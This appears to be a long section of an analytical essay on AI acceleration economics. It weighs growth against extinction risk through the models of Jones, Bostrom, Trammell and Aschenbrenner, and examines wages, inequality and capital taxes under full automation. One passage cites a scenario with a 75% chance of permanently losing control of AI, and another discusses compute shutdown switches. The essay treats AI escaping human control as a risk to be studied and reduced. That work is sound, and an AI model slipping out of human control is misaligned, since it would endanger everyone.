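If wages did fall that far, people without property would need some other income. In the manifesto, Andreessen rejects the most obvious one, a universal basic income, arguing that it would turn people into zoo animals farmed by the state. The complaint has some merit, since dependence on transfers does reduce people's control over their lives. But without a basic income, his prediction that people will benefit depends entirely on their wages holding up.

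### Who keeps the gains from innovation

The manifesto's best evidence comes from William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, whose *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) estimated that innovators keep about 2.2% of the value of their innovations. Andreessen rounds this to 2% and infers that innovation is philanthropic, since others gain roughly $50 for every $1 the innovator keeps.

Nordhaus studied how much of the productivity gains in American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001 became profit above the ordinary return on capital, and how much competition passed on through lower prices. He estimated that an innovator at first keeps about 7% of the gain, and that this extra profit shrinks by about 20% a year as others copy the idea, while the gain to society continues.

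A simplified version shows how 7% becomes 2%. Suppose an invention saves society 100 every year for ever. The inventor keeps 7 in the first year, 5.60 in the second and 4.48 in the third. If *a* is the share kept at first, *d* the yearly rate at which it shrinks, and *r* the rate at which we discount future sums, the inventor's share of the total value is

*a* × *r* / (*r* + *d*)

With a discount rate of 9%, this gives 0.07 × 0.09 / 0.29, or 2.2%. Other assumptions give very different answers.

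| Share kept at first | Shrinks each year by | Innovator's share of total value |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 7% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 20% | 9.3% |
| 30% | 5% | 19.3% |

The bottom row might fit a company whose rivals can't copy it because they lack its data, chips or customers. Nordhaus's figure is an average over half a century in which most inventions were easier to imitate. AI may or may not be that hard to copy, since developers have often matched each other's models quickly.

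The estimate also excludes the ordinary return on capital, so it does not show how income divides between workers and owners. Innovators could keep 2% of the gains in an economy where the labour share was zero. The other 98% goes to everyone else as a group, including landlords who can raise rents when tenants have more to spend. These gains reach people largely through lower prices, so they do little for anyone with nothing to spend. The estimate also does not count it as a loss when a weaver loses his living. These omissions are reasonable for Nordhaus's purpose, which was to measure how much profit innovators capture, but they become a problem when someone uses the result to show that innovation benefits everybody.

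### Harms that prices leave out

The 2% also doesn't account for harms that nobody pays for. Oil companies sold leaded petrol for most of the twentieth century, and the lead damaged children's brains. Drivers got smoother engines, the companies made a profit, and national income included both. Faster growth under the same rules would have meant more lead. Nordhaus spent much of his career studying climate change, the largest such harm, and recommended a carbon tax.

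Andreessen argues that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology caused. The history of car pollution partly supports him, since engineers developed cars that could run without lead and converters that cleaned their exhaust. But manufacturers fitted the converters because governments limited emissions. Later technology also cannot undo irreversible harm, so the dispute over advanced AI is mainly about how much risk the extra growth would justify.

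Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, tried to keep Andreessen's optimism while meeting this objection. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he agreed that technology has done far more good than harm and that delaying it does harm. But because some inventions make it easier to attack people and others make it easier to protect them, he proposed developing the protective ones first. He called this d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. His examples include better vaccines, filters that remove viruses from indoor air, software that is provably free of certain bugs, and tools that help readers check what they see online. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a similar proposal two decades earlier.

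Buterin worried as much about abuse of power as about accidents. He favours defences that people can use for themselves, because people who rely on one government or company for protection have to trust it never to abuse its position. His is therefore the only one of the accelerationist programmes that treats control over one's own life as a goal in itself.

An e/acc supporter would object that nobody can tell in advance which technologies will mainly help defenders. A program that finds weaknesses in software helps owners repair them but also helps attackers exploit them. Buterin can reply that some cases are clear, since an air filter is hard to use as a weapon. He also relies mainly on funding and persuasion, which require much less of officials than a ban does. Nordhaus's estimate supports his case for funding. If innovators keep only 2% of the value they create, many useful inventions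 will not be worth their while to develop, and public money could pay for these. A likely example is an air filter that protects a whole office from one person's flu.

A harder problem for d/acc is that defences help only if they are ready in time, and building them faster does not slow the attackers. In a follow-up, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin accepted that defensive work might not be enough against very capable AI. He suggested making users and developers liable for harm. If that failed, he suggested a fallback that few e/acc supporters would call acceleration. Governments could build a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, using chips that stop working unless international bodies renew their permission each week.

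### Noys and the question of control

The cultural theorist Benjamin Noys coined the word "accelerationism" as a criticism in a 2010 book. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) argues that accelerationists treat technology as a mythical force rather than something people make and own. He says they then stop asking who controls it and propose merging with machines, which he considers a false solution. He thinks left-wing accelerationists, who hoped to use capitalist technology for socialist ends, made the same mistake to some degree.

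How the nine workers in the earlier example fared depended on whether the owner shared the proceeds. Bringing the machines in five years earlier would have produced the same division of income sooner and left less time to bargain over it.

Land answers that the time for such questions has run out, because institutions now decide so slowly, and events move so fast, that any institutional response would come too late. This argument has some force against a single country that tries to halt a technology its rivals are developing, but much less against one that wants to tax the technology's owners or give its citizens shares, because it can do either while the research continues.

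Noys is a critic of ideas and offers little evidence about how public control would work. The command economies controlled their technology and still left people poorer than those in neighbouring countries. But a narrower version of his point holds, which is that anyone who says acceleration will benefit people has to explain how the benefits will reach them, whether through ownership, wages or transfers. Andreessen says they will come through wages, but Land and the founders of e/acc see no need to explain this.

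### The advocates in 2025 and 2026

Noys judged that left-wing accelerationism had largely faded by late 2025, and that the name survived mainly in e/acc and among far-right extremists who use it for violence meant to bring on social collapse. The extremists otherwise have little in common with e/acc.

Land, meanwhile, had become better known than ever. Spike Art Magazine's *Nick Land November* described him as back in the spotlight. He told Sobchak that even cautious people now spoke of artificial general intelligence arriving in about 2027. He has not softened his view of what it would mean for people, but he conceded to Lê, with language models in mind, that his earlier despair about politicians strangling capitalism may have been a bit overstated.

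Verdon runs Extropic, which designs chips that compute using the random motion of electrons. The company publicly showed its first hardware in October 2025 and claims that its chips will use far less energy than today's AI chips.

Andreessen has moved from writing manifestos to political work. Sobchak describes him as an official adviser to the White House. In August 2025 his firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI. The fund had raised about $125 million by the start of 2026. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans.

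## How much danger faster growth would be worth

Andreessen warns that people will die if AI comes too slowly, while his critics fear that rushing it may kill everyone. Both could be right, so theeventual choice involves weighing one danger against the other. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) calculates the largest chance of human extinction that a society should accept in return for growth of 10% a year instead of 2%. The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra wealth stops mattering to people. Jones does not estimate how dangerous AI is.

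### The cutoff

Suppose a society has to choose once between two paths. On the slow path, consumption per person grows by 2% a year and AI adds no danger. On the fast path, everyone dies at once with probability *d*, and otherwise consumption grows by 10% a year for ever. Death counts as zero welfare. If V(slow) and V(fast) are the values of the two paths to a society that survives, the fast path is the better bet when

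(1 − *d*) × V(fast) > V(slow)

The largest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − V(slow) / V(fast).

The value of a path is the sum of each year's welfare, with later years counting for less. The following calculation is only an illustration and uses round numbers close to Jones's. Consumption starts at 1, the discount rate is 2% a year, and a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. That ratio comes from American figures of about $250,000 for a year of life and about $40,000 for average consumption.

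If welfare follows the logarithmic scale used earlier but starts at 6, it equals 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption. With growth at rate *g*, the sum is 6/0.02 + *g*/0.02². The slow path is worth 300 + 50 = 350 and the fast path 300 + 250 = 550, so a planner who used this formula would accept a chance of killing everyone of up to 1 − 350/550, or about 36%.

If welfare is 7 − 1/*c*, it also starts at 6 but can never exceed 7. The sum is now 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + *g*). The slow path is worth 350 − 25 = 325 and the fast path is worth 350 − 8.3 ≈ 342, so the cutoff drops to about 5%.

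After fifty years, consumption is 2.7 on the slow path and 148 on the fast one. With the logarithm, a year is then worth 7 on the slow path and 11 on the fast one. With the second formula, the figures are 6.63 and 6.99, so people on the slow path already have nearly the best life that money can buy. Faster growth would add little, while extinction would take almost everything from them. Even infinite consumption from the first day would raise the fast path's value only to 350 and the cutoff to about 7%.

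We can judge the formulas by the bets they imply people would accept. Someone whose welfare followed the logarithm would be indifferent to a coin toss that either doubled or halved her consumption permanently. Under the second formula, she would refuse that bet, and would be indifferent only if losing cut her consumption by a third instead of half. Most people would probably refuse the first bet. Jones also points out that a planner using the logarithm would accept any risk of extinction short of certainty in exchange for infinite consumption, an implication he finds unappealing.

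### Why longer lives raise the cutoff

An extra year of life adds almost 7 to the sum even for someone already rich, so the value of longer lives is not capped the way the value of wealth is. In Jones's model, the 2% discount rate combines 1% for impatience, after allowing for births, with a 1% chance of dying each year. If AI halved that chance, life expectancy would rise from 100 years to 200 and the discount rate would fall to 1.5%. By the second formula, the fast path would then be worth about 458, and the cutoff would rise from 5% to 29%. Longer lives account for nearly all of the increase, since the cutoff would be 26% even if growth stayed at 2%.

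Jones's own cutoffs use a parameter, γ, for how fast the returns to consumption diminish. Setting γ to 1 gives the logarithm, and setting it to 2 gives the second formula.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

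A later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With γ at 2, both figures are above the cutoff for an AI that only makes people richer, though 5% is only barely above it, and far below the cutoff for an AI that also doubles their lifespans. For anyone who accepts the survey's figures, whether the risk is worth taking therefore depends on how likely the medical gains are, and those gains are as speculative as the risk.

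The cutoff also depends on how fast the economy could grow without taking the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension* (Houlden, 2024) allows for growth from sources other than advanced AI. In the illustration, if safer inventions could raise growth on the slow path from 2% to 5%, the second formula's cutoff would fall below 2%.

In a simpler version of Jones's model, the danger lasts as long as the AI runs. Each year of running it raises consumption by a fraction *g* and brings a chance δ of losing everything. If a year of life is worth *v* times a year's consumption, running the AI is worthwhile as long as δ × *v* is less than *g*. Because *v* rises as people get richer, they should stop running the AI when *v* reaches *g*/δ.

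With growth of 10% and an annual risk of 1%, *g*/δ is 10. A society with log utility should then run the AI for 40 years, which would make it 55 times richer but carry a one in three chance of extinction. A society with γ of 2 should stop after 4.5 years, when it would be 57% richer and would have taken a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2%, *g*/δ is only 5, below the starting value of 6, so neither society should turn the AI on. The result depends heavily on the annual risk, and Jones invented both the 1% and 2% figures to show how the model works.

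### Paying to reduce the risk

People can't pay to make AI safer in either version, so in a 2025 paper Jones asks how much they should spend on safety if somebody is going to build AI anyway. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

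In Jones's baseline case, the risk of extinction is 1% over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. In 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

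These figures count only people alive today. Including one future population of the same size raises the baseline from 15.8% to 29.5%. The least certain assumption is how much spending can improve safety, because nobody has measured it.

### Whether speed could make people safer

In Jones's first paper, the slow path is safe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues that it is not safe if any dangerous technology already exists. A society that stopped inventing things today would still face the danger of nuclear weapons every year. Technological progress can lower the total risk by shortening the time spent at each dangerous stage and by bringing protective inventions sooner.

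Suppose a society has to become ten times richer before it is safe, and until then has a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year. At 2% growth, it needs 115 years and has about a 44% chance of catastrophe in that time. At 10% growth, it needs 23 years and the chance falls to about 11%. Faster growth is therefore safer unless it makes each year more than five times as dangerous.

Rich societies may also choose to be safer. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1 times a year's consumption, which is 6 at today's level and 69 once people are ten times richer, so they would give up much more to avoid disaster. The diminishing returns that make Jones's planner cautious are therefore part of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for faster growth. They expect risk to rise with wealth and then fall, a pattern they call a Kuznets curve after Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality does the same.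 *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether science does more good than harm, finds historical data consistent with models in which societies give safety higher priority over time.

In an earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) name two exceptions. Acceleration can raise the total risk if policy fails badly enough, or if acceleration itself is dangerous. Both may apply to AI. A participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft in 2019, objects that governments build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and would do so however rich they were. *The Economics of p(doom)* likewise notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that compete to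 build human-level AI. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but can make the result safer or more dangerous, depending on how much the firms already have.

Another reply, from a reader of *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x-risk and growth*, is that if the risk is low now and the dangerous stage lies ahead, hurrying towards it may be a mistake. People could instead spend a larger share of their resources on making that stage safer before they reach it.

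*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates two kinds of danger to show when a delay would help. State hazard comes from having a powerful AI in use, and grows with time. Step hazard comes from building a more powerful one, and depends on the size of the advance rather than its speed. Slowing down adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, so on its own it increases the total danger. It helps only if researchers use the extra time to make AI safer.

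Gan's numerical scenario takes its figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, people have a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI. That chance can fall to 8% if a company first devotes all its computing power to safety research and then follows its original plan no more than a year late. Customers then lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value from the first two years. The 75% figure is a judgement, and the 8% figure depends on safety research being productive enough. But the scenario shows that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument about speeding up all technology together does not settle whether to build AI before doing the work that makes it safe.

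### People alive now and everyone who might live

For Jones's planner, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse. On the total view, it is far worse because it also prevents all later lives.

Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) considers what is lost by delaying technology if possible future people count too. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) summarises the earlier paper's conclusion that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. Suppose civilisation will last a billion years if it survives, and every year will be equally good. A million-year delay would lose 0.1% of its value. On the total view, that delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.1 percentage points.

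Bostrom's 2026 paper instead takes a person-affecting view and considers only people who are already alive. About 170,000 of them die every day. He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, so that everyone's yearly risk of death was that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it at once raises life expectancy if (1 − *d*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true when *d*, the chance that it kills everyone, is below about 97%.

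That figure depends heavily on the assumed cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the cutoff would be 33%. The calculation also counts 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40, although few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die now. Bostrom allows for this in a later version, which recommends somewhat longer waits.

The 97% cutoff assumes that the only choices are now and never. If safety research lowers the risk over time, Bostrom's formula implies launching once the risk has fallen to

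(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the present yearly death rate of 1 in 40, *m*₁ is the later rate of 1 in 1,400, and *r* is the rate at which the risk declines. The table gives some results.

| Risk falls each year by | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its level | 69% | None | None |
| 10% of its level | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
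| 50% of its level | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

The longest wait is in the middle row, because waiting is pointless if research achieves little, and the work is soon done if it achieves a lot. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after developers have a system powerful enough to launch, because researchers can then test it directly. He suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years.

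The two views lead to opposite conclusions about the same delay. Suppose waiting one year would lower the risk from 10% to 9%. On Bostrom's figures, launching now gives people 1,260 more years on average, while waiting gives them about 1,244, because some of them die during the year. On the person-affecting view, they should launch now unless waiting would cut the risk by at least 2.2 percentage points. On the total view, if civilisation could last a billion years, they should wait, because the delay would lose a billionth of the future but save about a hundredth of it.

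Jones's calculation falls between the two, since it counts people born later but discounts their welfare. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, lowering the discount rate reduces the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%. Longer lives mean a larger population in his model because the birth rate stays the same. He finds that doubling lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50% if the number of births each year were fixed. If the Earth could support only a fixed number of people, longer lives would leave room for fewer births, and someone with the total view would lose most of this reason to accept the risk.

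The difference between the views also affects whether safety research helps. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that humanity as a whole might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, while selfish actors who want to survive should accept more. Spreading safety techniques could therefore increase the danger. At a risk of 98%, a selfish developer with Bostrom's cutoff would never launch superintelligence. If a new technique cut the risk to 60%, she would launch it, and everyone's risk would rise from zero to 60%.

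Governments need not adopt either view in full. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments can't base policy on concern for all future generations, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They say ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes, as do Jones's calculations for present people. Bostrom doesn't offer his calculations as a policy, and he warns that a badly designed pause could move AI development to less careful countries, require oppressive enforcement, or become permanent.

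### Who bears the risk and who gets the growth

Even if everyone faces the same risk and everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, as Jones assumes, people would disagree about the gamble. In the illustration with γ at 2, the cutoff is 10% for someone who starts with half the average consumption and about 0.5% for someone who starts with ten times the average. Bostrom similarly argues that the old, the sick and the poor should want superintelligence sooner, and that giving priority to the worst off strengthens the case for developing it quickly.

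Both arguments fail if the gains don't reach those people. The income of a worker with average consumption might still grow by only 2% a year on the fast path, because the machines' owners keep the rest. For her the two paths are equally good if she survives, so her cutoff is zero. If her income grows by 3% a year, her cutoff is about 1.5%. If her consumption stops growing, the fast path is worth 300 to her and the slow path 325, so she would reject the fast path even if it were perfectly safe.

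Averages can hide who benefits. Suppose only one person in ten gets the treatment that extends life to 1,400 years, and everyone else still has 40 years left. Average life expectancy after a successful launch is 176 years, so a planner who looked only at the average would accept a risk of up to 77%, even though nine people in ten would bear that risk without gaining any years of life.

The people who decide how much risk to take may also gain the most from it. An AI company's owners receive its profits but bear only a tiny part of the risk it creates. Jones calls such side effects huge, and thinks that without intervention the outcome is almost certainly not Pareto efficient. The usual remedy is for winners to compensate losers, but people who die can't be compensated afterward, so any payment for bearing the risk would have to come in advance, perhaps as shares in AI companies.

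## A fully automated economy owned by people

If advanced AI arrives without killing anyone, how well people live will depend largely on who owns it. This favourable case assumes that machines can do every productive task and obey their owners, that the owners are all human, and that the law protects what they own.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predict that unless governments tax capital heavily, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when full automation arrives, or to their heirs. They build on Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think this wasn't true in the past but probably will be in the future.

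### Why accumulating capital has raised wages so far

Suppose an economy has 100 machines that each earn their owners 4 a year, and workers who earn 600 in total. Capital's share of income is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. The owners then save enough to build another 100 machines, while the number of workers stays the same.

If machines need workers to run them, new machines add less than the old ones did. The return might fall to 2 per machine, so the total return on all 200 would still be 400. Total income would then be about 1,280, wages would rise to 880, and capital's share would drop to 31%. Capital and labour are **gross complements** when accumulating capital lowers capital's share of income.

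If machines can do much of the work by themselves, the return might fall only to 3.5. Capital income would then be 700 out of a total of about 1,370, wages would rise only to 670, and capital's share would rise to 51%. In that case capital and labour are **gross substitutes**, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1.

Most of the evidence, including a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that Trammell and Patel cite, is against Piketty's view that capital and labor had been substitutes for centuries. Among the most advanced economies, capital tends to earn a smaller share of income in those with more capital per worker. So when rich people saved more in the past, they lowered the return on each other's capital and raised wages, much as in Allen's account of how Britain's wage pause ended. Full automation would remove this correction, because robots would stay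 useful however few workers there were to run them.

### From unequal wealth to unequal income

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own, but most of them can still earn a wage. If wages became a negligible part of income and everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75.

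But people hold very different assets. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and a modest house in Kansas City isn't useful for automated production. Company shares are more likely to gain from automation, but the Gini coefficient for their ownership is probably well over 0.9. The richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half own 1%.

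As an illustration rather than an estimate, Trammell and Patel suppose that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95 if everyone then saved at the same rate, earned the same return and paid the same tax rate. A society would have a Gini coefficient of 0.95 if 5% of its people shared all the income equally and the other 95% got nothing. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

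Inequality would keep growing if some owners saved more or earned higher returns. Suppose one owner has 1% of all capital, and her capital grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's. She starts with 1/99 as much as the rest combined, and after *t* years that ratio has grown by a factor of e^(0.01*t*). She owns half of all capital when *t* = ln 99 / 0.01, or after about 460 years, and 99% after another 460 years.

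Automation could make her share of all capital grow much faster. If capital returns 5% a year and she reinvests all of it while everyone else reinvests four-fifths, her capital grows at 5% and theirs at 4%. If robots raise the return to 30% and everyone reinvests the same fractions as before, her capital grows at 30% and theirs at 24%, and she owns half of all capital after 77 years.

Great fortunes have usually broken up because heirs spent them or new entrepreneurs overtook them. Trammell and Patel expect both to happen less often, because trusts could stop heirs from spending and AI entrepreneurs would be owned. Rich investors may also keep earning higher returns than small investors. Private companies, which small investors mostly can't buy into, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. A few owners may also value accumulating wealth for its own sake.

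Even so, a rising Gini coefficient doesn't mean that anyone is getting poorer. In the first version of the example, everyone else's capital grows at 4% a year for 460 years, which would multiply it nearly 100 million times if natural limits didn't stop the growth first. The danger is to people who have no capital, because they own nothing that grows this way.

Poor countries could be in a similar position. Over the past 75 years or so, they have grown faster on average than rich ones because they had underused workers who became much more productive with imported machines and methods. Once machines can run without workers, that advantage will disappear, and a country's relative income will depend mainly on how much capital it starts with.

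### What happens to wages

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) models a machine that does exactly what a worker does. At first, adding one machine lowers existing workers' total wages and raises the income of people who own other capital, such as buildings and tools, by the same amount. The higher return encourages owners to build more of that other capital, which in the simplest case brings wages back to their original level. If 900 machines join 100 workers and other capital grows tenfold, output also grows tenfold. Each worker earns the same as before, but labour's share of output falls from, say, 60% to 6%.

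The transition could still be hard. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) simulate four paths to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can. If ordinary automation continues, output grows by about 2% a year and wages nearly keep pace. If machines take over every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the last tasks are automated. If this takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but they recover as capital accumulates and automation slows.

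Wages can fall before machines do everything, because displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks while there is still too little capital to make those tasks productive. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes this as a race between automation, which lowers wages, and capital accumulation, which raises them. If automation is fast enough, wages can fall even if it is never complete.

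Restrepo is more optimistic about the level of wages. Restrepo's model caps a worker's wage at the cost of the computing power that could replace them. Suppose replacing an accountant would take 100 units of computing power, each of which could produce 500 a year in its best use. She would earn 50,000. If computing power later grew a thousandfold, output would grow roughly a thousandfold too, but she would still earn 50,000. Machines would take over everything that growth depends on, such as producing energy, but might leave people some work in hospitality or the arts because computing power was more valuable elsewhere. Those workers would earn less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise automating their jobs would be profitable.

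How suddenly wages change depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, people move gradually from one task to another. If the obstacle is that nobody has written the right program, workers in a profession can earn high pay until the program appears, then lose much of it at once.

An economy can grow without workers buying anything, as long as the owners of capital spend their profits on new data centres, but this growth doesn't help the workers. The economist Alex Imas, Google DeepMind's director of AGI economics, makes this argument about growth in an interview that Patel published as *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*. He is answering the objection that an economy without wages would have no customers. Output would shrink, he argues, only if the owners wanted to buy nothing more and also refused to invest.

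So far there is little sign of mass unemployment. Imas told Patel in 2026 that AI's effect was barely visible in American data, apart from slightly weaker hiring of junior software developers. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also found no widespread displacement, but they estimated that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' preliminary figures for the third quarter show output rising much faster than hours worked. That could fit the early stages of automation, but one quarter is too short to show a trend.

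### Comparative advantage when land and energy are scarce

*Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Trammell, 2026) compares people in an automated economy to Italians in the world economy. Non-Italians vastly outnumber Italians and earn far more in total, but trade makes Italians richer than they would be if they were the only people on Earth. Wages could likewise rise even as labour's share of income fell towards zero.

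Restrepo uses this idea to prove that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. Suppose a representative group of workers left the automated economy and produced things for each other in the old way. They would produce as much as they did before AGI. If they had been contributing less than that in the automated economy, their departure would raise total output. But a competitive economy already maximizes output, so their wages there must be at least as high as before.

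The proof concerns workers as a group, so some could still lose. It also assumes computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. The workers who left would need land and energy, and the machines' owners would want those too. Suppose a village grows food worth 100 on land that rents for 20, which leaves the villagers 80. If a company offers 90 for the land to build a data centre, the villagers must pay 90 to stay, which leaves them 10. If they own the land, they keep the full 100.

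Restrepo points out that wages and land income combined would still rise, and expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy. That would help tenants only if supply grew fast enough to keep demand from machines from raising prices. The workers in Korinek and Suh's simulations are in a similar position, because they need existing capital that has become more valuable elsewhere. This probably explains why wages collapse in those simulations but not in Restrepo's model.

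Another difficulty, according to Patel, is that people could be too slow or unreliable to fit into production designed for machines. A person who takes an hour to approve something the rest of the system does in a second could cost a company money even if she worked for nothing. Comparative advantage guarantees her a job only if employing her costs little beyond her wage.

### Goods that only people can supply

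People may still find work supplying human-intrinsic goods such as live concerts. Imas thinks these could sustain a large "relational sector" extending far beyond performers. A patient might be happy for software to analyse her scans and fill in her insurance forms, but pay more for a human doctor to explain the diagnosis and comfort her. The argument holds only if enough customers will pay more for a human in enough jobs.

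Imas described an experiment in which people stated how much they would pay for an art print, with real money at stake. Some learned that a person had made it, others that AI had. When only one copy existed, people valued the human's print much more highly than the AI print. When there were 500 copies, the human's print lost much of its value, while the AI print's value didn't change. Imas thinks people pay for a connection with the artist, and that mass production weakens it. If he is right, relational work could employ many people, since one person can't form that kind of connection with thousands of customers. But the experiment shows only that people pay extra for a human's work today, not what share of their income they would spend on such work if they were a hundred times richer.

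Trammell gives a formula that shows how that share could grow. In one version, a person's welfare is

*N*(1 − e^(−*K*/*N*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods she consumes and *L* the amount of human services. Machine-made goods can never add more than *N* to her welfare, and human services can never add more than 1. The supply of human services stays at one unit per person, but machines can make ever more of everything else. When *K* is far above *N*, another machine-made good adds almost nothing, so people spend nearly all their money on each other's services.

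But *N* stays constant only if nobody invents anything new. The table compares a fixed *N* of 10 with an *N* that rises in step with *K*.

| Machine-made goods per person | Share spent on human services, no new kinds of goods | Share spent on human services, steady flow of new kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

Trammell expects something closer to the last column. He suggests that an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on singers. But inventors came up with new goods, such as cars and smartphones, and singers still receive a negligible share of income. Although only Coca-Cola can sell its original drink, that drink's share of American soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to under a fifth now because competitors kept introducing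 alternatives. Human services also take up the customer's time. If machines offer far better ways to spend an evening, people may skip a concert even when the ticket is free.

The analogies are weaker for medicine or teaching than for soda, because people may care much more about having a human doctor than about having the original Coke. Trammell accepts that he could be wrong, and Imas agrees that a fast enough flow of new machine-made goods could push labour's share to zero. Imas also says economists can't settle the question because nobody has systematically measured how much more people would pay to keep a person involved in each kind of service.

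Workers could do well even if Trammell is right about wages' share of income. If wages now make up 60% of income, then 1% of an economy a hundred times larger would give workers about two-thirds more in total. It is less certain how much of that total an ordinary worker would receive, since a few famous performers might get most of it.

### Taxes, basic incomes and shares for everyone

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They admit that it would slow growth. In an economy that grows by building more machines, anything that discourages saving lowers the growth rate itself.

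Capital would also be harder for one country to tax on its own. Suppose an investor has equal holdings in two countries and one raises its tax. She then puts all her new investment in the other. If capital returns 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one in around a decade, but if it returns 100%, this will take less than a year. Robot factories could also move to places with few skilled workers, where today's factories often can't operate.

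A tax on land would not slow growth or drive anything abroad. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that if a resource in fixed supply limits growth, its owners will receive the gains from technology, and a government could tax those gains without discouraging production. Trammell and Patel reply that natural resources earn only about 5% of world income and that this share may stay low for a long time, so the tax could not stop inequality from growing. But preventing poverty takes far less money than preventing inequality. If the economy were twenty times as large as it is today, 5% of income would equal everything the world now produces.

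A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would also raise money without discouraging saving, but Trammell and Patel note that it would not stop ownership from becoming more concentrated.

Governments also have to choose how to distribute the money. A basic income pays everyone the same amount. A negative income tax pays people with no earnings and gradually withdraws the payment as they earn more. Imas points out that this support can protect people from the day it becomes law, but he worries that people who can't earn a living would depend on whoever was in office for their basic needs.

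**Universal basic capital** would give everyone shares in companies instead. Korinek and Stiglitz discussed a narrower version in 2017, in which workers would receive shares so that they would gain along with innovators. A shareholder has a property right, which a government can't cancel as easily as a monthly payment. But shares take time to produce much income, and somebody has to decide which ones to buy. A fund that held only today's leading AI developers could lose nearly all its value if a robotics company overtook them. A broad fund would reduce that risk, though it would still miss companies that stayed private. Trammell told Patel that private companies make up well under a fifth of the value of larger American companies.

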